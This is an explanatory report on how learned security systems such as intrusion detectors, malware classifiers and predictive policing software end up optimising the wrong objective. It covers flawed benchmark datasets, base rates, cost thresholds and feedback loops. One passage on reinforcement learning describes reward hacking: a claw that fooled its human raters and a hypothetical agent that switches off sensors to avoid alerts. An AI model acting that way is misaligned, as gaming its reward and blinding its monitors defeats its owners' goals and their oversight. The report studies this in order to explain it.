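# Objective mismatch and specification errors in learned security systems

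## How a learned security system comes to have the wrong objective

A learned security system is software that finds its own rules for spotting or countering threats, from recorded examples or by trial and error. Organisations use such systems to detect break-ins on computer networks, plan patrols, find weapons in camera footage and defend networks automatically. Engineers must give the learning algorithm something it can calculate, such as the share of correct answers or a running score. This quantity, called the proxy objective, stands in for the intended objective, which is what the owners want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. An objective mismatch is a difference between the two that changes what the system does. The mistake or omission that causes it is a specification error.

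These errors are easy to overlook because nothing has malfunctioned. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue compiled at Microsoft and Harvard, describes the result as "formally correct but completely unsafe". Engineers have many chances to make such an error when they build an intrusion detector, a program that reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in.

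### From a wish to a training set

Suppose a company wants fewer damaging break-ins without taking up too much staff time or interrupting too much work. An algorithm can't optimise that goal directly, so engineers pick a target, usually whether each logged event is hostile or harmless. This target ignores severity, so a guessed password on a test machine counts the same as the theft of the customer database. Axelsson (1999) acknowledged in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that his own analysis did not distinguish between kinds of intrusion. Other detectors have a different target and flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. They can flag an accountant working at midnight before a deadline and miss a patient thief with a valid password.

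A system can also learn the wrong objective from its training logs. Attacks are rare, and Mersinas, Sobb and colleagues, in *Training Data and Rationality*, describe the historical record of them as small and not necessarily representative. Research teams often fill the gap with synthetic attacks or with data from several sources, and both can distort the data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. They found samples that were at least partly unrepresentative in 90% of the papers, and at least three pitfalls in every one. They warn that if most of the recorded attacks come from one part of the internet, a model may learn to flag that range of addresses instead of learning to recognize attacks. When they tested an Android malware detector, the web address of Google's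 app store was among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless, because the harmless samples came from that store and the malicious ones from Chinese app markets.

That review covers research prototypes, so it does not show how often commercial products have the same faults. Of the 135 criticised authors who were contacted, 49 replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. The list of pitfalls is still in use, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing any experiment.

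Someone must then label each event as hostile or harmless, but a dependable way of doing this would make the detector unnecessary. Researchers often use verdicts from scanning services such as VirusTotal, which are not always consistent. A model trained on those verdicts learns to predict them, including the mistakes. An intrusion that nobody noticed goes into the training set as normal traffic. A newer shortcut is to have a language model write the labels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) lists inaccurate machine-written labels among nine pitfalls of security research with language models. All 72 papers it examined had at least one of these pitfalls, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

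### What the loss function leaves out

Training needs a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. The algorithm searches for the model with the lowest average penalty. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observed that standard algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy implicitly treats all errors as equally bad, but in security, false alarms (flagging something harmless) and misses (failing to flag a real threat) seldom do equal harm. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the example of an airport, where searching an innocent passenger does far less harm than letting a bomb on board.

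Hostile events are rare, which makes this problem worse. If one event in 10,000 is hostile (the base rate), a program that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones is right 99% of the time, so the program that does nothing is more accurate. Ling and Sheng accept that if accuracy is the goal, and the test data have the same mix as the training data, predicting "harmless" every time is often the right thing to do. Engineers who have a different goal have to specify it, for instance by weighting misses more heavily during training.

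### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

The same detector looks worse still from the desk of the person who receives its alarms. Out of a million events, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it flags 1% of those, which is 9,999. The operator therefore sees 10,098 alarms, of which 99 are real: just under 1%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in one line:

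P(hostile | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

Reading "99% detection" as "99% of alarms are real" is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) presents this calculation as a puzzle about a medical test, then applies the reasoning to computer networks. Its main conclusion is that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. In the example above, raising detection from 99% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% increases it to about 50%.

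Axelsson's scenario was a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion record would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He assumed the traffic and intrusion figures rather than measuring them, and more attacks would raise the share of real alarms. But he estimated that attacks would have to make up about 30% of activity before the base rate stopped being a problem.

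A training set can hide this problem. If half the events in the set are hostile, 99% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. Elkan proved a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, and it is simplest in odds. On the balanced set, the odds that an alarm is real are 99 to 1. In the field, harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 9,999 to 1, so the odds become 99 to 9,999, a probability of 0.98%, as before. The correction holds only if the proportions of hostile and harmless events change but each kind looks the same in both places.

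### The threshold that the costs imply

Most detectors produce a score, which in the best case is the probability that an event is hostile. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold, which common software sets to 0.5 by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, warns that this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

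A better threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm on an event costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent costs p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M, which rearranges to p ≥ F ÷ (F + M).

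If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 99, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.01. The default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors cost the same. At 0.5, this company's detector would ignore an event with a 40% chance of being hostile, which costs 39.6 units on average, while flagging it would cost 0.6.

The alarms in the base-rate example were real with probability 0.0098, a little below 0.01. An owner with these costs who knows only that the alarm has gone off would therefore do slightly better to ignore it. Responding becomes the better choice when a miss costs about 101 times as much as a false alarm. Whether this detector is worth having depends on the ratio between these two costs, which the owners may never have stated.

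The formula also needs accurate inputs. Some classifiers rank events well but give poor probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type, naive Bayes, tends to push them too close to 0 or 1. In such cases, engineers can search for the best threshold on data set aside for the purpose. The costs must also be measured from a common baseline. Elkan criticised a published cost table for bank loans that assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. It is easy to make the same mistake in a detector's cost table, because an analyst's hour costs the same whether or not the alarm was real. If an investigation costs c and always stops the intrusion, and an undetected intrusion costs H, the right threshold is c ÷ H. In the formula above, M must then be H − c, the extra cost of a miss over a correct alarm. So "99 times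 as costly" describes an intrusion that does as much damage as 100 investigations cost.

### Who responds, and to what

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, so a specification that covers only raising alarms leaves out the operator's attention. Axelsson imagined a site with a single security officer who has other duties, and argued that a stream of false alarms would lead the officer to ignore them all. There were no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. From these he judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect, but the worry is decades older than intrusion detection software. He cites a 1948 source for the advice that a burglar should try to get round an electronic alarm while the building is in normal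 use, because guards used to false alarms at those hours are more likely to be lax if it goes off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Some security systems respond automatically, by cutting off a machine or resetting a password. Engineers often train these systems, called agents, by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a reward function. The reward function scores each state or action, and the agent learns to maximise its score. For example, it might add a point for every hour a server stays up and subtract fifty for a stolen file. It plays the same role as a detector's loss function, but the agent's actions also change what happens next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann,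 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its scores fail to match its designer's actual preferences.

Reward hacking means gaining high reward while defeating its purpose. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people scored a simulated claw on how well it grasped a ball. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned high scores. A network agent that earned a point for each hour without an alert could, in principle, earn every point by switching off the sensors.

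### The same average, a different worst year

An objective can be incomplete even when it assigns the correct cost to every outcome. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) points out that developers usually judge models by average performance, which can hide a disaster. For example, two defence policies might both cost $100,000 a year on average across 100 equally likely years. The cautious policy isolates suspicious machines early and costs $100,000 in interruptions every year. The lean policy costs $40,000 in 95 of the years, $300,000 in four, and $5 million in one.

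| Policy | Average loss | Loss not exceeded in 95% of years | Average of the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lean | $100,000 | $40,000 | $1,240,000 |

Expected utility theory is the standard way to express a preference between the two policies. Each outcome is assigned a utility, a number for how good it is for the decision-maker, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility. If utility rises in proportion to money, the policies tie. For a risk-averse decision-maker, each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the last, so they will accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid an extreme loss. A company with $10 million in reserve, whose utility is the square root of what it has left, prefers the cautious policy and would pay about $8,400 a year more for it than the lean policy's average cost. A company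 with the same utility function but only $5 million in reserve, which the worst year would ruin, would pay about $49,000 a year more. The two companies should therefore want different defences, even though they face the same threats and have the same policies to choose from.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, and it needs no utility function. The last column of the table shows it for the worst 5%. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) developed a practical method for minimising CVaR in finance, as an alternative to value at risk, which is shown in the column before. The lean policy looks safer by value at risk because that measure ignores how bad the worst 5% of cases are. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) has since applied CVaR to security design. It scores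 login rules by expected loss plus a weighted CVaR term and a penalty for lost privacy, because a single breach can be catastrophic.

People who run security systems consider more than expected loss when they make decisions about risk. Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, asked 78 participants, most of them working professionals, how much they would pay to reduce or remove various chances of loss. The study measured risk aversion by subtracting the resulting fall in expected loss from each offer. Overall, participants were risk averse when a loss was unlikely and risk seeking when it was likely, as prospect theory predicts. A companion study, *Are information security professionals expected value maximizers?* (2016), also found that professionals do not minimise expected losses, and added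 that risk assessment methods usually overlook such preferences.

The specification should reflect the owner's attitude to risk, so someone has to ask the owner what it is. The operators' attitude is not necessarily the right one to copy. The 78 participants were students and graduates of one university's security courses, and the researchers treat departures from expected value as possible biases that could cost an employer money.

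### Three sources of mismatch, and deliberate attack

A mismatch can come from the data, from the loss or reward, or from an unstated risk attitude, and the repair depends on the source. Better logs and labels can fix a detector trained on data that misrepresents the network. They will not fix a reward that favours the wrong outcomes, and may do harm. Ngo and colleagues note that an agent which plans with a biased reward can pursue the wrong goal more competently once its model of the world improves. Even perfect data and a correct reward do not make up for an omitted risk attitude, as the two policies show. In practice the sources also combine. For example, CVaR depends on the rarest losses, about which there is least data, and Löhr and colleagues warn that methods which ignore this uncertainty may fail where the model is most uncertain.

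A learned security system can come to have the wrong objective without anyone tampering with it. Siva Kumar and colleagues distinguish intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a model by corrupting its training data or disguising an input, from unintentional ones. The unintentional failures include reward hacking, incomplete testing and distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. This distinction needs care in security because every system there has adversaries. One way to draw it is to ask whether the failure would still occur if no intruder knew that the detector existed. A detector that has learned to associate attacks with a range of addresses will miss attacks from elsewhere whatever the attackers know, so that failure is unintentional. An intruder who gradually accustoms an anomaly detector to his presence,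 a danger Axelsson mentions, is attacking the detector itself. Unintentional flaws can still help attackers, since a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade, as Arp and colleagues point out.

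## Intrusion and malware detectors trained on unrepresentative data

Most research on learned intrusion detection uses a few public recordings of network traffic, and a flaw in one of them affects every detector trained on it. Researchers usually treat a high score on a held-back part of the same recording as a proxy for the intended objective, which is to catch later attacks on other networks. One of the best-documented gaps between the proxy and the intended objective involves the CIC-IDS2017 dataset.

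### How a flow-based detector learns

Computers send data over a network in small packets. Encryption hides the contents of many packets, and a busy network carries too many to inspect in full, so detectors often work from summaries, as El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026). Each summary, called a flow, covers the packets that two programs exchange over one connection. Software turns each flow into a row of several dozen numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets sent in each direction, their average size and the gaps between them. Someone then labels the row as harmless or as a type of attack.

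The random forest, a common learning algorithm, builds many decision trees and combines their predictions by vote. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, such as whether the sender transmitted more than ten packets. At each step the algorithm picks the question that best separates the labels in its training sample. It can therefore use any number that differs between the labels, whether or not that number has anything to do with attacking.

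Researchers usually hold back a quarter or a third of the flows for testing. They report recall (the share of attack flows that the detector flags), precision (the share of flagged flows that are attacks) and F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and has a maximum of 1.

Most of these detectors classify each flow separately. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that evidence of a real intrusion is often spread across many flows and several machines over minutes or days. Even a perfect flow classifier would therefore only partly do what a network's owner wants.

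### From an emulated air base to CIC-IDS2017

Real network traffic contains confidential information and is hard even for experts to label, so most public datasets come from test networks where researchers stage both the attacks and the ordinary work. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) surveys 89 public datasets and traces their history back to DARPA 1998, a project of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The project emulated an Air Force base with thousands of machines and recorded 32 kinds of attack over nine weeks, the first seven for training and the last two for testing.

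KDD Cup 1999 converted the DARPA recording into a table with 41 features per connection. It was easy to use and had few alternatives, so it was the standard benchmark for years. Critics found duplicate records, artefacts of the simulation, and attacks less stealthy than real ones. A later version, NSL-KDD, removed the duplicates. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that experts no longer recommend any of these datasets, though many recent studies still use them.

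The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made CIC-IDS2017 to improve on earlier datasets. From Monday 3 to Friday 7 July 2017, it recorded traffic on a small test network for about eight hours a day. Software agents modelled on real users produced web, email and file traffic, while the researchers launched 14 types of attack at set times. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into about 2.8 million flows with some 80 features each. A year later, the institute created CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in a similar way, using hundreds of machines on Amazon's cloud.

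Scores on both datasets were soon nearly perfect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) lists many studies with accuracy of about 99% and remarks that, taken at face value, these results would mean the problem was essentially solved. The studies were also hard to compare. CIC-IDS2017 has no official train/test split, and *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that no two of the studies it compared reported the same number of flows per class for that dataset.

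### The errors in CIC-IDS2017

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked the data by reading the source code of CICFlowMeter, inspecting the raw packets by hand, and rebuilding the dataset in stages.

The largest error was in how CICFlowMeter handled the end of a connection. Under TCP, which carries most of this traffic, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The packets that followed, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. These leftover flows, which Engelen and colleagues call appendices, made up 25.9% of the dataset. Some also caused the program to swap sender and receiver in the next flow. Because the labels depended on who had contacted whom, some attack traffic was labelled harmless.

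The labelling rule was also too broad. It marked a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's and a victim's address during the hours of that attack, whatever the flow contained. Many of these flows were failed or empty connections in which the attacker sent nothing. After the team repaired the flows and removed the empty ones, 27 of the 652 flows labelled as cross-site scripting (an attack that plants malicious code in a web page) remained. The largest attack class was faulty because it came from an outdated tool called Hulk. Hulk should tie up a web server by holding connections open, but this version sent requests for the server to close them.

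A second team then found duplicate packets, packets out of order, and an unlabelled port scan (a search for open entry points) on the Thursday of the recording. The scan accounts for about 64,000 flows, while the original dataset has 2,216 attack flows for that day. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, repeated the team's cleaning steps and removed about 2.6 million duplicates from 56.4 million packets. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the checks to the 2018 dataset and released improved versions of both datasets.

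### How the scores changed

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest, before and after their corrections.

| Class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

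Accuracy over the whole test set was 0.99 in both cases. Harmless traffic and a few huge attack classes dominate that average, so it did not show that the detector had been missing more than half of the botnet flows. The figure for cross-site scripting means little because it is based on only 27 flows, a quarter of which is about seven.

Part of the improvement comes from changing what counts as an attack. In the botnet recording, infected machines tried to contact the server that controlled them, and the server rejected about two attempts in three. Engelen and colleagues counted the rejected attempts as harmless for the test. They argue, reasonably, that a detector that looks at one flow at a time can't determine whether a failed connection belongs to a larger campaign. But a detector trained on the corrected labels learns to let these attempts pass, even though a network's owner would probably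 want to know that a machine keeps trying to contact a criminal's server.

Pekar and Jozsa reached a less alarming result. They trained random forests on the original data, two corrected versions and two versions they made themselves. Scores were high on all five, which they took as a sign that the method is robust to flawed data, though they also warned that high performance could hide the flaws. The warning seems the better reading of their results. The training and test flows came from the same version each time, so learning an error that was also in the test flows would not lower a model's score.

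### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a model separates classes by a feature that happens to differ between them in the data but has little to do with the underlying problem. Engelen and colleagues found an example in the botnet class when they measured which features their random forest relied on. The model was using packets marked RST (reset) to identify the botnet. A rejected TCP connection usually contains such a packet, so the model had learned to recognise failed connections.

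The correction moved the rejected connections to the other class, which made the *absence* of RST packets an important sign of the botnet. Their presence had been a sign before, in the same recording of the same malware. Whether a control server accepts a connection depends on the server's state, so a detector that relies on either sign could fail when the server behaves differently, a risk that the F1 score of 0.99 does not reflect.

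The forest also used shortcuts to tell the appendices of different attacks apart. It relied on four largely irrelevant features, including packet header length, which reflected the tools the researchers had used. Training on the corrected data sometimes led the model to use better evidence. Slowhttptest attacks a web server by sending it fragments of a request at intervals, and on the corrected data the forest began to use the time between packets, as a human analyst would. The F1 score for this class rose only from 0.98 to 0.99, even though the forest was now relying on different evidence.

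Campos suspects another shortcut in the 2018 set. A detector found a surprisingly large share of the cross-site scripting flows, even though flow records omit the text of web requests, where the signs of that attack appear. The detector may have relied on packet timings or sizes peculiar to how the researchers staged the attack, but Campos did not test this explanation. Researchers can prevent the most obvious shortcuts by deleting addresses, timestamps and port numbers before training, and can look for others by examining feature importance or fitting a small decision tree that imitates the detector.

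### Holding out whole attacks

A random split is also a problem because one run of an attack tool can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. Some go into the training set and the rest into the test set, so the detector is tested on near-copies of its training data. Campos first used a random split, the standard practice, then repeated the test with all the flows from each attack kept in either the training or the test set. Where the dataset did not identify separate attacks, Campos split the data by day of recording. Campos also trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The models only had to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, and the table shows the one with the highest F1 in each test.

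| Training and test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 set, random split | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 2017 set, whole attacks held out | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Corrected 2017 set, whole attacks held out | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| 2018 set, whole attacks held out | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |
| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |

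Removing near-copies accounts for only part of the fall from 0.997 to 0.596. Campos also changed the balance of classes in training, and some of the held-out attacks used tools absent from the training data. Testing on new tools is arguably fair, since an intruder can choose another tool.

The port scans may account for much of the recovery to 0.949 on corrected data. In the original recording, Thursday's scans were labelled "harmless" and Friday's were labelled "attack". A model tested on Friday's data had therefore learned from about 64,000 examples that scanning is normal. In a harder test, where the model had to name the type of attack, it recognised no examples of the class that contained the scans when the original labels were used, but most of them when the labels were corrected.

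### Moving to another network

The last two rows of the table use the uncorrected datasets, which have the same features and many of the same attack tools but come from different networks. The random forest trained on the 2017 set detected 68.3% of the attack flows in the 2018 set. The best model trained on 2018 data detected almost exactly the same share when the attack in question was left out of its training data. This rough comparison suggests that, when going from 2017 to 2018, the new network reduced detection little beyond the reduction already caused by unfamiliar attacks. The detector trained on the 2018 set and tested on the 2017 set missed 60% of the attack flows, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

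The choice of algorithm made a large difference. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, was the best model on the corrected 2017 data. But when trained on the original 2017 set and tested on the 2018 set, it detected only 23.5% of the attack flows. An engineer who chose a model by its score on one dataset could easily pick the wrong one for another.

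In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a less closely related pair of datasets: UNSW-NB15, a general benchmark from 2015, and TON_IoT, which records internet-connected devices. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. Trained on one and tested on the other, it reached 38.1% and 39.5%. This drop overstates the effect of changing networks, because the transfer tests used only the seven features the datasets share, while the tests within each dataset used all available features. Without a test on those seven features within a single dataset, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing information.

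One model, logistic regression, appeared to transfer well only because it flagged nearly every record as an attack and most of the test records were attacks. The model, which adds up weighted features to produce a probability, scored 77.8% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, with a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 77.9%. Together, these figures imply that about 78% of the test records were attacks and that the model flagged more than 99% of all records.

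### Attacks that the training data lack

Moving to a different network changes many things at once. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) kept the network fixed and removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data. The study used Liu and colleagues' corrected 2017 dataset, deleted duplicate flows, and set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows. It measured how many flows from the missing family each detector caught, averaged over six families and five repetitions with different random samples.

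| Detector | Known families, 2017 | Missing family, 2017 | Missing family, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| Transformer neural network | 99.9% | 22.8% | not tested |

The averages hide large differences between attack families, with some detected almost completely and others hardly at all. Every detector caught nearly all the distributed denial-of-service flows when that family was left out of training, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which look similar. XGBoost caught 10% of the port scans and 4% of the password guessing. The random forest caught more than 80% of the port scans in two of the five repetitions and about a quarter in the other three, so its success depended on which flows happened to be sampled.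 Weighting every flow equally, instead of every family, raises the random forest's average to 85.1% and XGBoost's to 70.0%, because the easy families are also the largest.

Zaro also trained two detectors on harmless traffic alone. These look for anything unusual, so they need no examples of attacks, but at the same threshold they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on average. Many harmless flows are unusual too, and an attack raises an alarm only if it is more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic. For the same reason, AUROC, a common summary measure, can be misleading. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, which means that a randomly chosen scan flow outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time, but only one scan flow in ten passed the threshold.

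### Malware, time and class mix

Splitting data randomly into training and test sets lets a malware detector train on programs newer than those it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined whether published F1 scores of up to 0.99 meant that Android malware detection was solved, and concluded that two faults in experimental design commonly inflated such scores. It demonstrated this with three published classifiers and 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

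Temporal bias arises when a model trains on apps that are newer than some of those it is tested on, which is impossible in use. New malware often descends from older malware, so a model that has seen the descendants has an unfair advantage with the ancestors. Spatial bias arises when the share of malware in the data differs from the share in the field. TESSERACT, the testing software that the team released, enforces three rules:

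- Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
- The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from that same period. Otherwise a model can separate them by age, which is another shortcut.
- The share of malware in the test set must be realistic.

The last rule matters because F1 depends on the base rate, as does the share of alarms that are real. A detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.92 if half the test apps are malicious, but 0.77 if one in ten is.

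Researchers who follow the rules can see how a classifier's performance declines as malware evolves and compare remedies, such as retraining it on selected new samples. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. It also lets researchers limit a comparison to a set period, such as the next three months, which is closer to the decision an operator has to make.

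Recent work on networks suggests the same, though the recordings are too short to show decay over years. Zaro repeated the 2017 experiment with the earliest 70% of each family's flows for training and the latest 30% for testing. Detection of known attacks barely changed for the tree-based models but fell to 96.2% for the convolutional network. After a gap of hours or days, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, or at least 4,000 extra alarms per million harmless flows. Goldschmidt and Chudá write that a benchmark dataset has to stay fixed for researchers to compare detectors fairly, but that it becomes less realistic every year as a result.

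These faults were already known by 2020, when Arp and colleagues included them in a list of ten pitfalls and showed on several security tasks that these pitfalls lead researchers to overestimate performance. A decade earlier, Sommer and Paxson had explained why machine learning struggles to find new attacks in network traffic, and the 2020 survey repeated their call to test systems outside the "closed world" of the laboratory. In their 2026 review, El Mahdaouy and colleagues still find many studies that ignore the order of events or never test on a second dataset.

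### How much better data and tests can repair

The evidence supports much of the argument that the trouble lies in a few badly made recordings and careless tests, and that both are fixable. In Campos's study, correcting the 2017 dataset raised the best F1 from 0.596 to 0.949 under the same strict test. In Zaro's study, the time-ordered split did not much reduce the detection of known attacks.

A stricter split, however, makes the estimate of a detector's performance less flattering and more accurate, but it does not improve the detector. Correcting the labels does improve it, but only for the attacks in the recording. In Zaro's experiments, which used corrected data without duplicates, three of the four detectors still missed more than half of the flows from an unfamiliar family, averaged over families. When the time-ordered split was also used, the random forest's average fell from 76.2%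 to 69.6%. Correcting the labels does not remove selection bias, because the dataset still contains only the attacks that one team chose to stage in one week of July 2017.

The transfer results are less decisive. Campos moved models between uncorrected datasets, so bad labels may account for some of the loss, and left out the corrected 2018 set because its 63 million flows needed too much computing power. Zaro trained and tested only within a sample of that set. Training on the corrected 2017 data and testing on the corrected 2018 data would show how much of the loss the corrections remove. Even a good result would cover only two staged networks with largely the same attack tools. Goldschmidt and Chudá stress that every real network has its own users and layout, and that the same attack will probably look different on each.

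Some repairs need no new data. Campos trained a separate detector for each type of attack, which raised recall for distributed denial-of-service attacks in the 2018 set from 0.2% to 68.4%, though about half of that detector's alarms were false. Retraining on recent traffic from the owner's network may also help, but someone has to label that traffic.

Testing how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks takes less work than fixing the detector. Zaro notes that holding out an attack family takes only a few extra training runs, and the main experiment, with all its repetitions, took 76 minutes on a rented graphics processor. The dataset is more often the obstacle, because few public ones record which flows belong to the same attack. Campos advises that a dataset without this information may be unsuitable for rigorous evaluation, however popular it is.

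## Predictive policing trained on police records

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where and when crime is likely. Its owners want less crime, or at least patrols in the places that need them most, but its proxy objective is to predict the next entries in a police database. By directing patrols, the software can also influence which entries officers add, whereas training detectors on CIC-IDS2017 doesn't change the recording behind it.

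### From crime reports to boxes on a map

The best-documented product is PredPol, which its makers renamed Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method. The software takes in the date, time, type and address of each recorded crime and nothing about the people who live nearby. It divides the map into squares 150 metres wide and estimates a crime rate for each square at time t:

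λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, based on the past 365 days. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, the way seismologists model aftershocks. On average each crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast at first and half as much a week later. Once a day the software re-estimates these numbers and marks the 20 highest-scoring squares for each shift on a map.

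The formula has no term for patrols, so it can't distinguish a naturally quiet square from one where officers have been deterring crime. The fitting method is also slightly mismatched to the task, because it selects the values that best explain crime in every square, although only the top 20 matter. Mohler and colleagues suggest that a loss function based on those 20 would work better.

A larger problem is that the database includes only offences that somebody reports or an officer discovers. Victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, according to official US figures cited in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the technology news site The Markup. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and a patrol that finds no crime is weak evidence that none occurred.

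### Drug offences in Oakland

Nobody has a complete list of crimes to check police records against. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, avoided this problem by studying drug offences, because a public health survey measures drug use independently of the police. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a set of imaginary residents who match the city's demographics, to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

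Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly and varied mainly with population density, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. It mostly chose places already over-represented in the records. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all groups. The algorithm had no information about race, but location was enough to produce the disparity.

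In a second simulation, officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes went into the next day's data. The crime forecast for the targeted squares exceeded the forecast for the other squares by a growing margin.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was the offence with an independent measure. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. This only partly answers the second objection. Private use may be evenly spread while the street dealing that neighbours complain about is not, and a force that responded to complaints would then have uneven records too. A 200-fold gap would be hard to explain this way, though.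 The second simulation does not depend on where drug users live, but its 20% figure is an unmeasured assumption.

### How nearly equal districts come apart

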